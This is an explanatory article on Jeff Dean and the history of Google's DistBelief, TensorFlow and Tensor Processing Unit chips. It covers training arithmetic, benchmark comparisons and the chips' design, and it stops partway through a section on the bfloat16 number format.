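# Jeff Dean, TensorFlow and TPUs: the software and chips behind Google's AI scaling

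## Background: why Google's neural networks outgrew its computers

Jeff Dean is a computer scientist who worked at Google from 1999 to 2026 and helped build two of the systems the company used to scale up its neural networks, the programs behind most of modern AI. One is TensorFlow, a software library for building and training neural networks, which Google released as open source in November 2015. The other is the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that Google designed for neural networks and has used in its data centers since 2015. A shortage of computing power led Google to develop both. By 2012 its researchers had networks that recognized speech and images much more accurately than before, but training the largest took clusters of ordinary machines. Running just one of these networks for the public seemed likely to require as many computers as Google already had.

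Dean finished a doctorate at the University of Washington in 1996 and joined Google in 1999. The company then had 20 people, according to the technology news site GeekWire, or 25 or 26, as Dean recalled to Patel in the podcast interview *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. Much of his early work there was on infrastructure, including MapReduce, a system he wrote with Sanjay Ghemawat for spreading a data-processing job over a large cluster. In 2011 he joined Google X, the company's laboratory for experimental projects, to explore neural networks, according to Fortune's *Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, is quietly betting on the next wave* (2025). He went on to co-found the research team Google Brain and later became Google's chief scientist.

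Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis, the outgoing head of its AI laboratory, announced Dean's departure on August 5, 2026, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Dean left to found Discovery Loop with Ghemawat; Oriol Vinyals, a former research vice president at Google DeepMind; and Quoc Le, another co-founder of Google Brain. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its business is automating research with software that proposes an experiment, runs it, evaluates the result and repeats the process thousands of times. At the launch, Dean and Jordan Jacobs, an investor, explained that the company's first target is machine learning research, which makes the founders its first customers. In December, Dean (2026) reported in *Our Seed Round* $1.2 billion in first funding, a team of 43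 and more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, but no results that an outsider could check.

Pichai described Google as a founding investor and cloud partner in the venture, and GeekWire reported that Google will supply computing power for at least the first year. Neither Pichai in August nor Dean in December gave the size of the investment. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) relays Dean's comment to the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. Dean's continuing tie to Google matters for the history below because most of the testimony about why Google built its own AI hardware comes from Dean or Google, and much of it dates from years after the events.

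### Training, inference and matrix multiplication

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers by weights (the network's parameters), adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function. In symbols, a layer turns an input x into f(Wx), where W is a matrix (a table) of weights and f is the simple function. Inference means running a trained network on a new input, such as a snippet of speech, to get an answer. Nearly all the computation in inference is the multiplication by W at each layer. When the network processes many inputs together, they form a matrix too, and each layer multiplies one matrix by another.

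Training is the search for good weights. The program runs some examples through the network, measures how wrong the answers are, and then works backward from the last layer to the first to find how the error would change with each weight. The backward pass is known as backpropagation, and it produces a gradient, one number per weight. The program then changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

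w′ = w − ηΔw

Here Δw is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this step with a small batch of examples each time. The backward pass requires two more matrix multiplications at each layer, one to carry the error down to the layer below and one to compute the gradient, so a training step takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same examples.

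*Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, a 2012 paper by Dean, Corrado and colleagues, described a speech network that took in 440 numbers representing a fraction of a second of sound, passed them through four layers of 2,560 units each, and scored each of 8,192 possible speech sounds. Multiplying out the layer sizes gives about 42 million weights, so the network did about 42 million multiplications each time it classified a moment of speech. At three times the computation of inference, one training pass through the 1.1 billion examples took about 140 quadrillion multiplications. Training requires more computation at first, but it ends, whereas inference continues for as long as people use the product and grows with the number of users.

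Other kinds of network arrange their layers differently but use much the same arithmetic. In *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, Dean (2019) described most models as different combinations of a handful of operations, listing matrix multiplication first.

### The 1990 thesis

In his last year as an undergraduate, Dean came across neural networks in a class on parallel computing and wrote his thesis on how to spread their training over many processors. Synced's *Jeff Dean’s 1990 Senior Thesis Is Better Than Yours* (2018) gives the title as *Parallel Implementation of Neural Network Training*. The thesis is short, and Dean recalled that the C code took up many more pages than the prose.

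Dean tried two training methods on a machine with 32 processors. In the first, which he called pattern partitioning, every processor held a copy of the whole network and worked on its own share of the examples. Researchers now call this data parallelism. In the second, a form of model parallelism, each processor held a different part of the network, and the examples passed from one processor to the next. Data parallelism requires the whole network to fit on each processor, and the processors have to combine what their copies learn. Model parallelism removes that size limit, but the processors depend on one another's results and spend time sending them. According to Synced's summary, the speed-up from pattern partitioning grew with the size of the network and the amount of data.

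The networks themselves could solve only toy problems. Dean told Patel that he had naively expected 32 processors to be enough to train really good ones, but that they needed "about a million times more compute" before they worked on real problems, around 2008 to 2010. He credited Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, but that can explain only part of the increase. In the 2019 paper Dean gave the doubling time of processor performance as 1.5 years up to 2003 and two years from then to 2010. At those rates, a single processor became roughly 5,000 times faster between 1990 and 2010. The remaining factor of about 200 had to come from graphics chips or from using thousands of processors instead of the 32 used in the thesis. This is a rough estimate because Dean gave the million figure in conversation and had not measured it, but it suggests why someone who built large clusters for a living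 was well placed to return to the problem.

An earlier project, in 2007, had shown Dean that a model can work and still be too slow to offer to the public. Google's translation team had won a government-run contest with a system that took 12 hours to translate a sentence, because it looked up word statistics on disk about 100,000 times for every word. Dean spent two or three months with the team, compressed the statistics (counts of five-word sequences, drawn from two trillion words of text) and spread them over the memory of 200 machines. By his account to Patel, the time per sentence fell to around 100 milliseconds. The system was not a neural network, and better software on ordinary machines was enough to make it usable.

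### DistBelief

When Dean took up neural networks again in 2011, many researchers were training them on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips for rendering images that can also do many calculations at once. A GPU then typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory, so it did little to speed up the training of networks that did not fit. Google had large clusters of machines with general-purpose processors (CPUs), so Dean and colleagues used those. They considered using MapReduce, but it was poorly suited to repeated computation, so they wrote DistBelief, which TensorFlow later replaced. Twelve people signed the 2012 paper, with Dean first and Le among the others, and they did not specify who built which part.

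DistBelief combined the two methods from the thesis. It could split a network across several machines, which exchanged numbers only where a connection crossed from one machine to another. It could also train many copies of the network in parallel, each on its own share of the training data. The copies needed a common set of weights, so DistBelief kept the current weights on a parameter server, which was itself a group of machines. With ten machines, each one stored and updated a tenth of the weights.

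The main training method, Downpour SGD, went like this:

1. A copy of the network fetches the current weights from the parameter server.
2. It runs a small batch of examples from its own share of the data and computes the gradient.
3. It sends the gradient to the parameter server, which adjusts the weights straight away, without waiting for the other copies.
4. The copy fetches the weights again, which by now include changes from other copies, and goes on to its next batch.

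The third step makes the method asynchronous. In the usual synchronous form, every copy has to finish its batch before the weights change, so one slow or broken machine delays them all. In Downpour SGD, a broken machine stops only the copy it belongs to, which is important on a cluster where some machine is usually failing.

There is a cost, though. While one copy is computing its gradient, the others have already moved the weights, so the gradient is slightly out of date when it arrives. The machines in the parameter server also run independently, and at any moment some weights may have had more updates than others. Dean and colleagues were frank that there was little theory to show that this was safe for neural networks. They found that it worked remarkably well in practice, and they had two remedies for when it did not. They began training with a single copy and let the others join later.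 And they used Adagrad, an existing technique that gives each weight its own learning rate. For weight i at step K,

ηᵢ,ₖ = γ / √(Δwᵢ,₁² + Δwᵢ,₂² + … + Δwᵢ,ₖ²)

where γ is a constant. A weight that has already had large gradients takes smaller steps from then on, which Dean and colleagues guessed was what kept the most volatile weights steady under the stream of late updates.

They tested a second method, Sandblaster, in which a coordinator program hands out small portions of a very large batch and gives more of them to faster machines. Near the end of the batch, it assigns the unfinished portions to several machines and uses the first result returned for each, a technique similar to one in MapReduce. Sandblaster needed less communication than Downpour SGD but more machines to reach the same accuracy in the same time.

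The paper's measurements are the firmest evidence from this period, and they show that splitting a single network across machines made it faster, but by much less than the number of machines used. The 42-million-parameter speech network ran fastest on 8 machines, at 2.2 times its speed on one. Adding more machines slowed it down because the added communication outweighed the extra computing power. The largest network, an image classifier with 1.7 billion parameters, ran more than 12 times faster on 81 machines than on one, about 15 percent of a perfect 81-fold gain. At this scale, much of the potential speedup was lost while machines sent data or waited for the slowest among them.

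Running many copies of the speech network worked better. A cluster reached the same accuracy in less than a tenth of the time that a GPU needed, and the fastest setup was Downpour SGD with Adagrad and 200 copies. But this compared a cluster with a single GPU, and Dean and colleagues said they wanted the shortest training time regardless of the resources used. The result is good evidence that Google could train networks faster with the machines it already had, but not that CPUs were an economical way to do it.

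The image classifier was the better argument for the whole approach, since a network that large did not fit comfortably on any one machine. The team trained it on 16 million images in 21,000 categories, and it classified more than 15 percent of test images correctly, whereas a random guess would be right about once in 21,000 tries. This was a relative improvement of over 60 percent on the best earlier result that the team knew of. The team described the network as 30 times larger than any in the earlier literature (the figure is 100 times in the abstract on the conference's website).

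### The speech-recognition estimate

DistBelief made it possible to train these networks, but serving them to Google's hundreds of millions of users was arguably harder. When the better speech recognizer was ready to become a product, someone at Google estimated that running it on CPUs would require doubling the number of computers in the company's data centers, Dean wrote in the 2019 paper.

*TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024), an article on Google's cloud website, gives the fullest account of the assumptions. In it, Dean recalled a calculation for "hundreds of millions of people talking to Google for just three minutes a day." Neither account includes the working, but the first part is easy to reconstruct with illustrative figures, which are not Google's own. If 100 million people each talked for three minutes a day, they would produce 300 million minutes of speech. A day has 1,440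 minutes, so on average about 208,000 people would be talking at any moment, and Google would need capacity for that many simultaneous streams. For 300 million people, it would need capacity for 625,000. The real requirement would be higher because people talk more at some hours than at others, and Google has to provide for the busiest hour.

Each stream takes a lot of computation. The 2012 speech network worked on overlapping slices of sound 25 milliseconds long, so following live speech would require running it more than 40 times a second, or at least 1.7 billion multiplications per second for each person talking. It is unclear whether Dean's estimate used that network or a later one. He also did not say how many computers Google had at the time, so nobody outside the company can check whether the streams would have required doubling that number.

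The accounts are vague on other points too. Dean placed the estimate after the accuracy gains of mid-2012 and gave no number of users for it, while Gartenberg, writing in July 2024, dated it to "just over a decade ago", which could mean a year or more later. More importantly, Dean wrote in 2019 that the estimate rested on "bold-but-still-plausible" assumptions about how much more people would use speech recognition once it became more accurate. The doubling was therefore a forecast of what Google might need if the improved speech recognition became popular, and a lower guess about usage would have shrunk it in proportion.

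Even a rough estimate was alarming, because speech was only one of many products in which Google expected to use neural networks. Dean pointed out that even if Google could afford to double its fleet, doing so would take a long time, because it would have to pour concrete for new buildings, sign contracts for wind power, and order and install the machines. He wrote that the exercise led the team to start thinking about specialized hardware, first for inference and later for training. The first resulting chip was the TPU.

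## TensorFlow: how it works, why Google released it and what became of it

Google built TensorFlow because DistBelief had become hard to change. In *TensorFlow*, a paper for the systems conference OSDI, Abadi, Barham and colleagues (2016) described the problems their more advanced users had with DistBelief. Users assembled networks from ready-made layers, and anyone who wanted a new kind of layer had to write it in C++, which many machine learning researchers knew less well than Python. Changing the training rule was harder still. Adding momentum, for example, required modifying the parameter server. Momentum is a common refinement of SGD that moves each weight by a running "velocity" built up from its gradients over many steps. Every worker machine also followed one fixed training routine, which did not suit networks that contain loops or pairs of networks that train against each other.

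DistBelief was also built for large clusters of CPUs. Trying a model on a workstation first, or running a trained model on a phone, often required separate software. TensorFlow's designers wanted one system for clusters, workstations and phones. They replaced DistBelief's ready-made layers with small operations, such as "multiply" and "add", that users could combine in Python. They also made the weights and the rule for updating them part of the user's program.

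Dean's exact share of this work is hard to determine. *TensorFlow*, the white paper that accompanied the release (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015), lists its 40 authors alphabetically and gives little detail about who built which part, though it names Dean and Rajat Monga, the technical lead, as the authors to contact. On his Google profile page, *Jeffrey Dean*, Dean called himself "one of the primary designers and implementors" of the initial system and said he made the case for releasing it. His place as a contact author is consistent with his own account.

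### How a TensorFlow program runs

A TensorFlow program of that period worked in two phases. It first described the computation as a dataflow graph, a network of operations with tensors (arrays of numbers) flowing between them. It then ran the graph, usually thousands or millions of times with different data.

The white paper's example is a single layer, relu(Wx + b). One node in the graph multiplies the weights W by the input x, the next adds a list of further weights b, called biases, and a third applies relu, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Further nodes compute the cost C, a measure of how wrong the output is. W and b are variables, special nodes whose contents are kept from one run to the next.

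TensorFlow then adds the backward pass by itself. It traces the path from C back to W and b and, for each operation on the path, adds a node that computes that operation's gradient from the gradient of the operation after it. Writing z for Wx + b and y for relu(z), the new nodes compute

dC/dz = dC/dy where z is positive, and 0 elsewhere

dC/db = dC/dz

dC/dW = (dC/dz)xᵀ

where xᵀ is x written as a row, so that the last product is a matrix of the same shape as W. The gradient nodes are ordinary parts of the graph, and so are the nodes that subtract a fraction of each gradient from the weights.

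Next, TensorFlow assigns each node to a device, such as a CPU or GPU. The 2015 version simulated a run of the graph in advance. For each node, it compared the devices that had a kernel (a device-specific implementation) for that operation and chose the one that would finish soonest, including the time to move the inputs there. Users could add constraints, such as "only on a GPU". This greedy method placed one node at a time, and in 2016 Abadi and colleagues still described near-optimal automatic placement as an open question.

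Suppose W, x and the multiplication go to device A and everything else goes to device B. The connection from the multiplication to the addition now crosses between devices. TensorFlow cuts the graph there and puts a Send node on A and a Receive node on B. The gradient has to travel the other way, so it adds a second pair from B to A. With some small made-up numbers, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, −4), let x = (1, 1) and b = (0.5, 0.5), and let the correct output be (3, 0). The cost is half the sum of the squared errors, and the learning rate is 0.1. One training step then runs as follows:

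1. Device A computes Wx = (3, −1) and sends it to B.
2. Device B adds b to get (3.5, −0.5) and applies relu to get (3.5, 0). The first number is 0.5 too high, so the cost is 0.125.
3. Device B computes dC/dz = (0.5, 0), changes b to (0.45, 0.5) and sends the gradient to A.
4. Device A multiplies the gradient by xᵀ and changes the first row of W to (0.95, 1.95). The second row stays the same.

On the same input, the layer would now give 3.35 instead of 3.5. W never left device A, and only two short lists of numbers crossed between the devices.

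The Send and Receive nodes also synchronize the devices. The addition on B cannot start until its Receive node has the product, so no central program has to schedule each operation. A master process sends each machine one request per step, which Abadi and colleagues considered important for running on large clusters. If a machine fails, TensorFlow abandons the step and restarts from the last saved copy of the variables.

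In this example, device A stores W and applies the updates, as DistBelief's parameter server did. It has this role only because of how the graph is laid out. A researcher who wants to use momentum can add a variable for the velocity and a few arithmetic nodes without changing TensorFlow itself.

### The release in November 2015

Dean and Monga (2015) announced the release in *TensorFlow* on November 9, 2015. The main reason they gave was that DistBelief was so entangled with Google's internal systems that sharing research code outside the company was nearly impossible. They promised that the research team would share TensorFlow versions of its published ideas. In a companion post, *TensorFlow*, Google said it hoped researchers, engineers and hobbyists would exchange ideas faster through working code than through papers alone. Google chose the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change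 and redistribute the software, including in commercial products. Dean and Monga gave no commercial reason for the release, though Google may have had one.

The first public version of TensorFlow ran only on a single machine. Dean and Vinyals (2015) promised the multi-machine version "soon" in *Large Scale Distributed Systems for Training Neural Networks*, a conference tutorial that December. They also said that the biggest performance improvements come from large distributed systems, so the first release lacked the feature that mattered most for scaling. Google also did not release EEG, an internal tool that traced a run in enough detail to show where machines were losing time.

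Google gave different figures for how much faster TensorFlow was than DistBelief. Dean and Monga wrote that it was twice as fast on some benchmarks, while the companion post gave a figure of up to five times. The white paper reported that Inception, an image classifier, trained six times faster. All three may be right for different tasks, but the white paper left its performance section for a later version, and outsiders could not run DistBelief to check.

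TensorFlow was slow at first compared with other public software. Soumith Chintala, who later co-created PyTorch, timed several libraries on AlexNet, a well-known image network. One forward and backward pass took 326 milliseconds in TensorFlow and 96 in Torch, an older library. Much of the gap came from their using different versions of cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural network routines. With the older version that TensorFlow used, Torch took 231 milliseconds. Dean and Vinyals showed these results in their tutorial and blamed various overheads for the rest of the gap. They said the next release would match Torch's 231 milliseconds and that TensorFlow would move to the newer cuDNN later.

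None of this seems to have put many people off. By November 2016 users had downloaded TensorFlow more than a million times. Inside Google, more than 60 teams had used it by May 2016, according to the draft of the OSDI paper *TensorFlow* (2016), and more than 150 had by the final version six months later.

### The 2016 measurements

The OSDI paper finally gave speed measurements and described the set-up. On one desktop machine with an Nvidia Titan X GPU, TensorFlow had caught up with Torch. Both took 81 milliseconds per training step on AlexNet, and they were within 6 percent of each other on three other image networks. Neon, a library with hand-written GPU code, was faster than TensorFlow on three of the four networks. Where Neon's lead was largest, it took 320 milliseconds and TensorFlow took 540. Abadi and colleagues attributed the tie with Torch to both libraries using the same version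 of cuDNN, so these results mostly show that TensorFlow's own code added little overhead.

To test how TensorFlow scaled, Google researchers trained a newer version of Inception on an internal cluster of GPU machines, with seven processes holding the weights. Throughput rose to 2,300 images per second with 200 workers, but each added worker contributed less because the workers competed for access to the processes that held the weights.

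These experiments also weakened the case for asynchronous training, which DistBelief had used to avoid waiting for slow machines. GPUs cut the number of machines a job needed from thousands to hundreds, which made it practical to wait for all of them. A typical synchronous step took only about 10 percent longer than an asynchronous one, although the slowest steps were much worse. To shorten those, the team ran a few spare workers and ignored whichever results arrived last. In a 50-worker job, four spares gave the shortest step, at 1.93 seconds, but three gave the largest speed-up after accounting for the extra machines, at 9.5 percent.

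A test on a language model is more relevant to the new design. The model's last layer multiplied its input by a 512 × 40,000 matrix of weights, and TensorFlow could do that multiplication on the machines that stored the matrix. Adding a second such machine sped up training more than increasing the number of workers from 32 to 256.

The paper measured how fast the system processed data, not how long a model took to reach a given accuracy. The 2015 tutorial has some evidence on training time. Training synchronously, 50 copies of Inception got as far in 19.6 hours as 10 copies did in 80.3. That is about four times as fast with five times the machines, a much better speedup for the added machines than DistBelief got from splitting one network across machines.

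### Static graphs and TensorFlow 2

The other main complaint concerned the two-phase design. TensorFlow computed values only after the Python code had finished describing the graph. A programmer could not simply print a value halfway through, and an error might appear during the run, far from the line that caused it. Even Google's engineers found this difficult. When they moved Inception from DistBelief, they had to arrange 36,000 operations correctly. One check was to set the learning rate to zero and confirm that the old and new versions computed the same loss. Loops and conditions were also awkward, because the program had to express them as special nodes in the graph.

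Torch ran each operation as soon as the program reached it, an approach now called eager execution. Abadi and colleagues rejected this approach because building the whole graph first let TensorFlow optimize across operations, queue up work for a GPU without waiting for intermediate results, and move the same model from a cluster to a phone. But they admitted that some users had "begun to chafe" at fixed graphs, especially in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and the computation may depend on what happens along the way.

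Google responded in 2019 with TensorFlow 2, which made eager execution the default. Programmers could still mark a function for TensorFlow to convert into a graph when speed or portability mattered. Eager execution addressed the complaint about everyday use, but code that runs one operation at a time still misses optimizations that require the whole graph.

### XLA and JAX

The compiler is the part of TensorFlow that has lasted longest on TPUs. The 2015 white paper mentioned early work on a compiler that would turn a piece of a graph into a single optimized routine. XLA (Accelerated Linear Algebra) does this for TPUs. One of its main techniques is fusion. If the three operations in relu(Wx + b) run separately, each of the first two writes its result to memory and the next operation reads it back. A fused routine can add b and apply relu before it writes anything to memory, which avoids storing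 and rereading the two intermediate results.

Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, described XLA as the one constant in TPU software since the second generation of the chip in 2017. Early on, programmers wrote in TensorFlow, and a "bridge" translated their graphs into XLA's format. The paper describes JAX as today's system of choice for programming TPUs. JAX is a Google library that takes numerical functions written in Python, derives their gradients and compiles them with XLA. Jouppi and his colleagues work at Google and were writing about its own chips, so the paper is good evidence that JAX has displaced TensorFlow there but provides little evidence about the rest of the field. Gupta and Krishnan (2025), two Google Cloud engineers, likewise introduced the company's AI software through JAX, PyTorch and XLA.

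### PyTorch on TPUs

Outside Google, the leading library is PyTorch, which Meta developed from 2016 and handed to the Linux Foundation in 2022. Van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026), two of whom work for Google, called it the "#1 ML framework" in their presentation *TorchTPU*. Usage figures are scarce. Сизов (2026), in *Google приєднався до Amazon у атаці на Nvidia*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, reported that by some estimates 85 percent of AI applications use PyTorch, but did not say whose estimates. Even if the figure is right, TensorFlow and JAX could be used in more than the other 15 percent, since one application can use several libraries.

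PyTorch's popularity is a problem for Google's cloud business, because customers whose code runs only on Nvidia's GPUs cannot easily rent TPUs instead. Google's first attempt at a solution was PyTorch/XLA in 2020. According to Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchTPU*, its users had to rewrite parts of their programs, wait through long compilations and do without eager execution. In mid-2025 Google began work on a replacement, TorchTPU, with Meta's help, and released it as open source in October 2026. In principle, a user can now run a program on TPUs by changing the word "cuda" (for Nvidia chips) to "tpu". The team checked this on the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and some of Google Cloud's largest customers already use TorchTPU in production.

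TorchTPU still relies on XLA, but it handles the old conflict between eager execution and graphs in a new way. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which the programmer writes ordinary eager code and the software groups operations into larger pieces before passing them to the chip. Google measured programs running 50 to more than 100 percent faster this way than when operations are sent one at a time. A developer may still have to change a model that already runs to get full speed from the chip. Many PyTorch models, for instance, divide part of their work into blocks 64 numbers wide, which suits other hardware, but current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at widths of 128 or 256.

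## The Tensor Processing Unit: how it works and how it changed

The widths of 128 and 256 come from the square grid of multiply-and-add units that does most of a TPU's arithmetic. Google's engineers chose this arrangement for the first TPU, which they began designing in late 2013, and later training chips have kept it.

### Who built the first TPU

People at Google had talked about putting GPUs or custom chips in its data centers since 2006, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). Few programs could use such chips then, and Google could run those few on spare machines at almost no cost. The speech-recognition estimate, which the paper dates to 2013, strengthened the case for custom chips. Google set a goal of ten times better cost-performance than GPUs and had the new chip working in its data centers 15 months later.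 The team started with FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture, but dropped them because they were too slow to compete with GPUs.

Dean contributed mostly at the start. He publicized the estimate and wrote in 2019 that "we decided to start an effort" to design the chips. He was therefore an early advocate, but his wording doesn't show who made the decision. He is one of the paper's more than 70 authors, all of whom except David Patterson worked on the TPU, but the paper does not specify what Dean did. It names Norman Jouppi as the project's senior architect and thanks Luiz Barroso and James Laudon for helping to start it. The chip's design is best credited to Jouppi's hardware team. Dean later brought machine learning researchers and chip designers together.

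### Why neural networks suit a special chip

Dean said a specialized chip is worthwhile for neural networks because they tolerate low precision, use only a few kinds of operation, and do not need the elaborate control machinery of a CPU.

Low precision saves energy and chip area. Multiplying two 8-bit integers can take a sixth as much of each as multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the savings for addition are even larger. Because neural networks rely on a few kinds of operations, designers can give most of the chip to matrix multiplication and still run almost any network. The chip also needs little control logic. A CPU has circuits that predict which instruction will come next and which data the program will need, but these would be wasted on a neural network, which repeats a sequence of multiplications that is fixed when the program is compiled. Control logic took up only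 2 percent of the first TPU.

Dean compared the TPU to the signal-processing chips that telecom companies adopted in the 1980s. Both are specialized, but neural networks have far more uses than signal processing, so the same chip can handle speech, images, translation and search.

### Inside the first TPU

TPU v1 was a card that plugged into an ordinary server, whose CPU sent it instructions. It read weights from 8 gigabytes of memory beside the chip and kept inputs and intermediate results in a 24-megabyte buffer on the chip. The chip fed the weights and the buffered data into a systolic array, a grid of 256 × 256 units that each multiplied two 8-bit integers and added the product to a running sum.

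The weights enter the grid from the top before the multiplication starts, and each unit holds one of them. The inputs enter from the left and move one unit to the right every clock cycle. Each unit multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the sum arriving from the unit above and passes the new sum down. The finished sums come out at the bottom.

The layer from the TensorFlow example shows this on a two-by-two grid. Its weights had the rows (1, 2) and (3, −4), and its input was (1, 1). The left column of the grid holds 1 above 2, and the right column holds 3 above −4.

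1. The first input number enters the top left unit, which computes 1 × 1 = 1 and passes it down.
2. The first number moves to the top right unit, which computes 3 × 1 = 3. The second number enters the bottom left unit, which computes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the first output.
3. The second number moves to the bottom right unit, which computes −4 × 1 + 3 = −1, the second output.

This is the same (3, −1) as before. Another input can follow one tick behind, so a full grid completes one set of 256 sums per tick. A separate circuit then applies a function such as ReLU, and the results go back to the buffer as input for the next layer.

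Each input number is used in 256 multiplications after a single read from the buffer. This saves energy because reading a large on-chip memory uses far more energy than the arithmetic. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, estimated that the grid cuts the energy overhead of each computation by more than a factor of ten. The idea dates from the 1970s, but mainstream chip designers had largely forgotten it.

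The peak speed follows from the size of the grid. Each of the 65,536 units does one multiplication and one addition per tick, at 700 million ticks per second:

65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 91.8 trillion operations per second

Google rounds this to 92 trillion. Reaching it would require every unit to do useful work in every clock cycle, and most of Google's applications fell far short of that.

### The 2017 measurements

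Jouppi and colleagues tested the chip on six applications that represented 95 percent of Google's neural network inference. These included part of Google Translate, the Go program AlphaGo and RankBrain, which helps rank search results. They compared the TPU with two other chips from the same data centers, an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU. On average across Google's mix of applications, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. Its performance per watt was 83 times the CPU's and 29 times the GPU's. Google summarized these results by saying that the TPU was 15 to 30 times faster and had 30 to 80 times better performance per watt.

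The per-watt figures leave out the power used by the TPU's host server. With that included, the TPU's performance per watt was 34 times the CPU's and 16 times the GPU's. Speeds also varied widely around the averages. One image network ran 71 times as fast on the TPU as on the CPU, while one language network ran no faster on the TPU than on the GPU.

Limits on response time explain part of the TPU's lead. Processing many inputs as a batch raises a chip's output but makes each user wait longer. The developers of one application needed 99 percent of answers within 7 milliseconds. At about that limit, the GPU could process only 16 inputs at a time, which held it to 37 percent of its maximum output. The TPU could process 200 at a time and reached 80 percent of its maximum.

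The comparison with the CPU somewhat favored the TPU, because Google ran the CPU in floating point and the TPU in 8-bit integers. When the engineers wrote an 8-bit CPU version of one application, it ran about 3.5 times as fast. If all six applications had gained as much, the TPU's advantage in performance per watt over the CPU would still have been 12–24 times, down from 41–83 times.

### The memory bottleneck

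Memory bandwidth limited the speed of four of the six applications. TPU v1 could read 34 billion weights per second, at one byte each, while its grid could do about 46 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second. To keep the grid busy, the chip had to use each weight about 1,350 times before fetching the next. The most common kind of network used each weight once per input, or 200 times for a batch of 200 inputs. Counting each multiply-and-add step as two operations, this limited the chip to 13.6 trillion operations per second, about 15 percent of its peak, and the measured speed was 12.3 trillion.

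Larger batches would have helped, but they would have exceeded the response-time limit. The team calculated that giving the TPU the K80's faster type of memory would have roughly tripled its average speed and added about 10 watts per chip. They had left it out because of the 15-month schedule.

Dean made the same point about reuse in terms of energy in February 2026, in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*. Moving a parameter from memory on the far side of a chip to the multiplier can cost about 1,000 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the multiplication itself costs about 1 or less. If a batch has B inputs, they share the cost of the move:

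energy per multiplication ≈ 1,000/B + 1 picojoules

Each multiplication uses about 1,001 picojoules with one input and about 5 with 256, some 200 times less. These are round numbers from a conversation, and actual energy use depends on the chip and the distance, but they show why companies process many users' requests together even though each user would get the fastest answer from a batch of one.

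### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia responded within days of the paper's release. Tyson (2017), in *Nvidia responds to Google TPU benchmarking comparison*, reported that chief executive Jensen Huang objected that the K80's design dated from 2009 and that Nvidia had never optimized it for deep learning. Huang pointed instead to the newer P40, which Nvidia rated at 26 times the K80's inference performance. Google's average for the TPU was 13 times the K80, so Tyson calculated that the P40 was twice as fast as the TPU. That calculation is unreliable because it combines Nvidia's own figure with an average over Google's six applications. The TPU had the higher peak 8-bit speed, at 92 trillion operations per second to the P40's 47 trillion, and the P40 drew 250 watts.

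The TPU team replied in a 2018 article, *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*. They argued that the K80 was the right GPU to compare with the TPU because it used the same generation of manufacturing and came out six months before the TPU went into service. They added that a newer GPU should be compared with a newer TPU. They also said the P40 lacked the memory error checks that Google required in its data centers, so they never ran their applications on it.

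The reply fairly defends Google's decision in 2015, when the company could not have bought a P40. But Huang was right that the comparison could not show how custom chips would perform against GPUs in general. Some of the TPU's lead came from its support for 8-bit integers, which the K80 lacked and Nvidia added to its next chips.

### Why training needed memory, links and pods

In late 2014, while the first TPU was still being manufactured, the team realized that training had become the bottleneck in producing new models. Jouppi recalled that people thought a training chip would be too complicated, "so we decided to build a training chip plus a supercomputer."

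Inference can discard a layer's output once the next layer has used it, but training has to keep those outputs for the backward pass. So training needs more memory and moves more data to and from it. To supply this, TPU v2 used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the chip and delivered 700 billion bytes per second, compared with 34 billion for v1's memory. The designers also replaced the fixed circuit for functions such as relu with a programmable unit, because researchers were constantly trying new training methods.

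A single TPU v2 chip was still much too slow to train Google's production models. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) estimated that it would take 60 to 400 days. Google wired 256 of the chips into a pod, which would take between about 6 hours and a day and a half if the work divided perfectly.

Dividing the work among chips is efficient only if the links between them are fast, because in synchronous training the chips combine their gradients after every batch. Google built its own links, which Jouppi said were 50 times as fast as Ethernet at a tenth of the cost. Each TPU v2 connected directly to four neighbors in a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join up. On pods of 1,024 TPU v3 chips, three production models ran at 99 percent of a perfect 1,024-fold speedup. Two others reached only 40 and 14 percent, because they depended on embeddings, huge tables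 that turn words or other items into lists of numbers. A grid of multipliers is poorly suited to looking up scattered table entries, so TPUs have a small separate processor for it, the SparseCore.

### bfloat16

Eight-bit integers were too coarse for training at the time, because gradients vary enormously in size. TPU v2 used bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google's software already had. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a mantissa that holds its digits. Standard 32-bit numbers have 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. Bfloat16 keeps all 8 exponent bits but only 7 mantissa bits, whereas the standard 16-bit format has 5 and 10. A gradient of 0.00000001 becomes zero in the standard 16-bit format but not in bfloat16. However, bfloat16 is less precise and rounds 1.001 to 1, so TPUs multiply in bfloat16 but add up the products in 32 bits.

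The shorter mantissa also makes the multipliers smaller. Dean gave the rule that multiplying two numbers with M mantissa bits takes an array of (M + 1)² full adders, small circuits that add single bits:

- 32-bit: (23 + 1)² = 576
- standard 16-bit: (10 + 1)² = 121
- bfloat16: (7 + 1)² = 64

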